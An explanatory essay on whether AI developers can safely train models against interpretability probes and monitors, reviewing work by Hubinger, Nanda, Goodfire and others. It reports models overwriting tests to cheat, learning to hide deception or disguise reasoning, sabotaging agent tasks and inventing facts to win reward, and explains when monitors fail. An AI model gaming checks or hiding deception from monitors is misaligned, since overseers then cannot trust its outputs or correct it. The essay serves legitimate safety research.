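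Suppose 10 of every 100 models that a company trains are deceptive, and its detector catches 8 of them. If the company discards those 8, 2 of the remaining 92 (about 2%) are deceptive. If it instead trains the 8 until they pass, and half become honest while half learn to hide their deception, 6 of the 100 are deceptive and the detector can't find any of them. Training reduces the number of deceptive models from 10 to 6, but discarding the 8 and starting again, as Olah proposed, would have been safer. Amodei's plan to retrain and rescan a model that fails its scan falls between the two, because it creates some pressure to hide even if the scan never directly affects the reward.

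### Which change is easier to learn

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the weak point, because two changes that earn the same score may not be equally easy to learn. Neel Nanda made this reply in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that training generally favours whatever is easiest to learn. The detector therefore has to be extremely robust if a model can do well at its task only by defeating it, but if behaving as intended would work just as well, defeating the detector only has to be harder to learn than the good behaviour.

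Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a coding task in which the two options have definite values. A small model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could cheat by overwriting the tests. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and deducts 3 points each time. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the average rewards are

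$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honesty pays better here. But if the monitor caught less than 75% of cheating, and nothing else changed, cheating would pay better.

Real monitors make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit during training. When Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors instead, even a 70% accurate one restrained cheating at least as well as real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training. A detector's accuracy on a model that hasn't been trained against it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal. Making problems easier to solve honestly also helped. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones.

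### Hubinger's tech tree

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger ranked the abilities that interpretability would need from easiest to hardest. He calls a tool robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers train on its output. For example, suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalise the model until the tool no longer shows this. The tool is robust if the model has really stopped caring about the coins.

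He also separates understanding a chosen part of a model from knowing whether something exists anywhere in it.

| Level | What researchers could do | What the tools must withstand | Progress Hubinger saw in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model | Ordinary use | Good, with scale the main obstacle |
| 2 | Understand how those parts develop during training | Ordinary use | Some, such as work on when induction heads form |
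| 3 | Train on what the tools show about a part | Training | Essentially none |
| 4 | Tell whether a non-deceptive model has a property anywhere | Ordinary use | Very little |
| 5 | Understand how such properties develop | Ordinary use | None described |
| 6 | Train a non-deceptive model to have or lack such a property | Training | None described |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops | A deceptive model | None described |
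| 8 | Train deception away | Training and a deceptive model | None described |

Level 3 depends on level 2 because researchers need to see whether a training step improved the model or exploited a flaw in the tool. Hubinger expected level 7 to be harder than level 6 because a deceptive model could be as intelligent as the people studying it. Training has direct access to a model's internals and uses far more computation than the model does when it runs, but it moves in small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow.

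Relaxed adversarial training requires level 6, and Hubinger would start to believe that a solution to alignment was within reach if researchers achieved that level. Level 6 tools fail on deceptive models, but developers could use them early to train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This only works if deception does require it. Developers can't do the same with the tools of levels 4 and 5, because they can rely on those tools only if they already know that the model isn't deceptive.

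### Goodfire's experiments

The interpretability company Goodfire is the most prominent advocate of using these tools in training, and it has a commercial interest in whether they keep working when used this way. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with two of Goodfire's leaders, the company has several large customers and recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

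Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to control what a model learns from each training example. Suppose the examples show someone solving maths problems while talking like a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. If $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$, which shows how changes in the activations there would affect the training loss, the involvement of feature $i$ is

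$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, and $f_i$ and $d_i$ are again the feature's activity and direction. Developers could then keep the maths and reject the pirate talk. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might make this choice for every example.

Goodfire acknowledges that the obvious methods fail. If developers remove the pirate directions from each update, the model learns the same thing another way. Training directly through a probe tends to make the probe unreliable without changing the behaviour. Goodfire aims to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. It says other algorithms can select which parts of an update to keep, but its essay reports no results for the pirate example. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a critic accepted that choosing among the parts of an update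 differs from penalising bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference would matter.

The company's main published test is on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked the factual claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to locate such claims and predict which were false.
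2. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and Gemma's reward depended on that score. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only part of this came from training. The trained model making fewer false claims by itself accounted for 10 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model reduced hallucinations by around 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

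The probes were very cheap. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini do it.

Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to game its reward. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The probes that flagged false claims still caught 56–61% of hallucinations, but this is weaker evidence because training didn't use their output as a reward. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation showing it. The researchers checked samples by hand and acknowledge that more training might change the outcome.

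### What other researchers found

Wong and colleagues had less success reducing hallucinations. Their model wrote short biographies and learned to pad them with invented facts because the reward favoured detail. Their best probe-based method reduced hallucinations by only 9%, while their best method using a language model as judge reduced them by 86.2%. The probe had detected 68% of false claims in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to pad its biographies.

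In a medical chat task where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, both methods reduced this behaviour to about the level of a model whose reward had no such flaw. The successful probe method discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, which gives the model less information about the detector.

Goodfire's better result on hallucinations could come from its frozen copy, but the two experiments also differed in their models, training data and probes. To find out, someone would have to run the same experiment with and without the frozen copy.

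Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tried updating the probe as the model changed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), they trained language models to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta D,$$

where $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for the activations at token $t$, with scores above 0 indicating harmful or dishonest text. $D$ measures how far the model's ordinary predictions have drifted from the original's, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The first term reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower, whether or not the behaviour has improved.

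With a fixed probe, that term reached zero while the models remained substantially harmful. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmfulness fell. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, a score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. General abilities hardly declined in either case.

The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. In the honesty experiment, the new probes ranked a dishonest passage above an honest one 98–99% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model. For harmfulness, the figures were 85–90%, compared with 88–89% for the original model. This goes against one of Nanda's guesses, as he had been more worried about refitted probes than fixed ones because constant pressure from new probes might leave a model with thoughts that no probe could read. That could still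 happen with more training or more capable models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports that information can remain readable after a particular probe has failed.

A new probe still needs labelled examples, though, and developers looking for an unknown goal would have none.

The training didn't always produce the intended behaviour either. When someone asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Outright refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests, and many of the other responses were garbled. The honesty experiment went better, producing coherent answers that challenged false premises. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave had already found mixed results in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). The outcome depended on the quality of the detector,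 the training algorithm, and how strongly training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Some work has therefore reached Hubinger's third level. Researchers can sometimes train on a signal from inside a model, improve the model's behaviour and still read the signal afterwards. But they have done this only for a few properties that they could name in advance and illustrate with examples, mostly in small models. Relaxed adversarial training needs the sixth level, where the tools would have to cover the whole model.

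### Holding some tools back

Even if training on these tools works, developers may need to reserve some of them as independent tests. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that after training on a model's behaviour, developers can still check its written reasoning, and after training on its reasoning, they can still check its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper level left to check.

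Nanda says the current convention is to allow training on behaviour, discourage training on written reasoning, and mostly ignore internals. Some evidence supports the restriction on reasoning, since Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can lead a model to disguise it. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to discourage training on internals too before anyone has done the research. He also points out that "internals" covers many tools, so if simple probes stop working, more complex ones or activation oracles might still work.

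Goodfire suggests that developers divide the tools, training with ones that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower, more thorough ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model. The company calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. It also admits that many tools share assumptions about how models represent things, so training that defeats one could defeat others.

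The coding experiment had a similar result. Training the model against one AI judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30–34%. The judges read the model's answers, not its activations, so the result may not apply to interpretability tools. But it shows that keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate.

The better the tests are, the more developers would lose by spoiling them. In February 2026 Nanda said that there were no lie detectors he trusted, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in system cards was still experimental. Probes have looked more useful since then. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate AI monitor did. For one large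 model, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

Another worry in the comments was that companies would adopt any useful training method until someone proved that it caused hiding. A company could test a method for this problem before adopting it by planting a known flaw in a model, training the flaw away using one set of tools, and then checking whether it is gone using a different set and new tests of behaviour. Until a method passes such tests, companies should keep their best detectors out of training. They can train on a detector later, but once they do, it is no longer an independent test of that model unless they go back to an earlier version.
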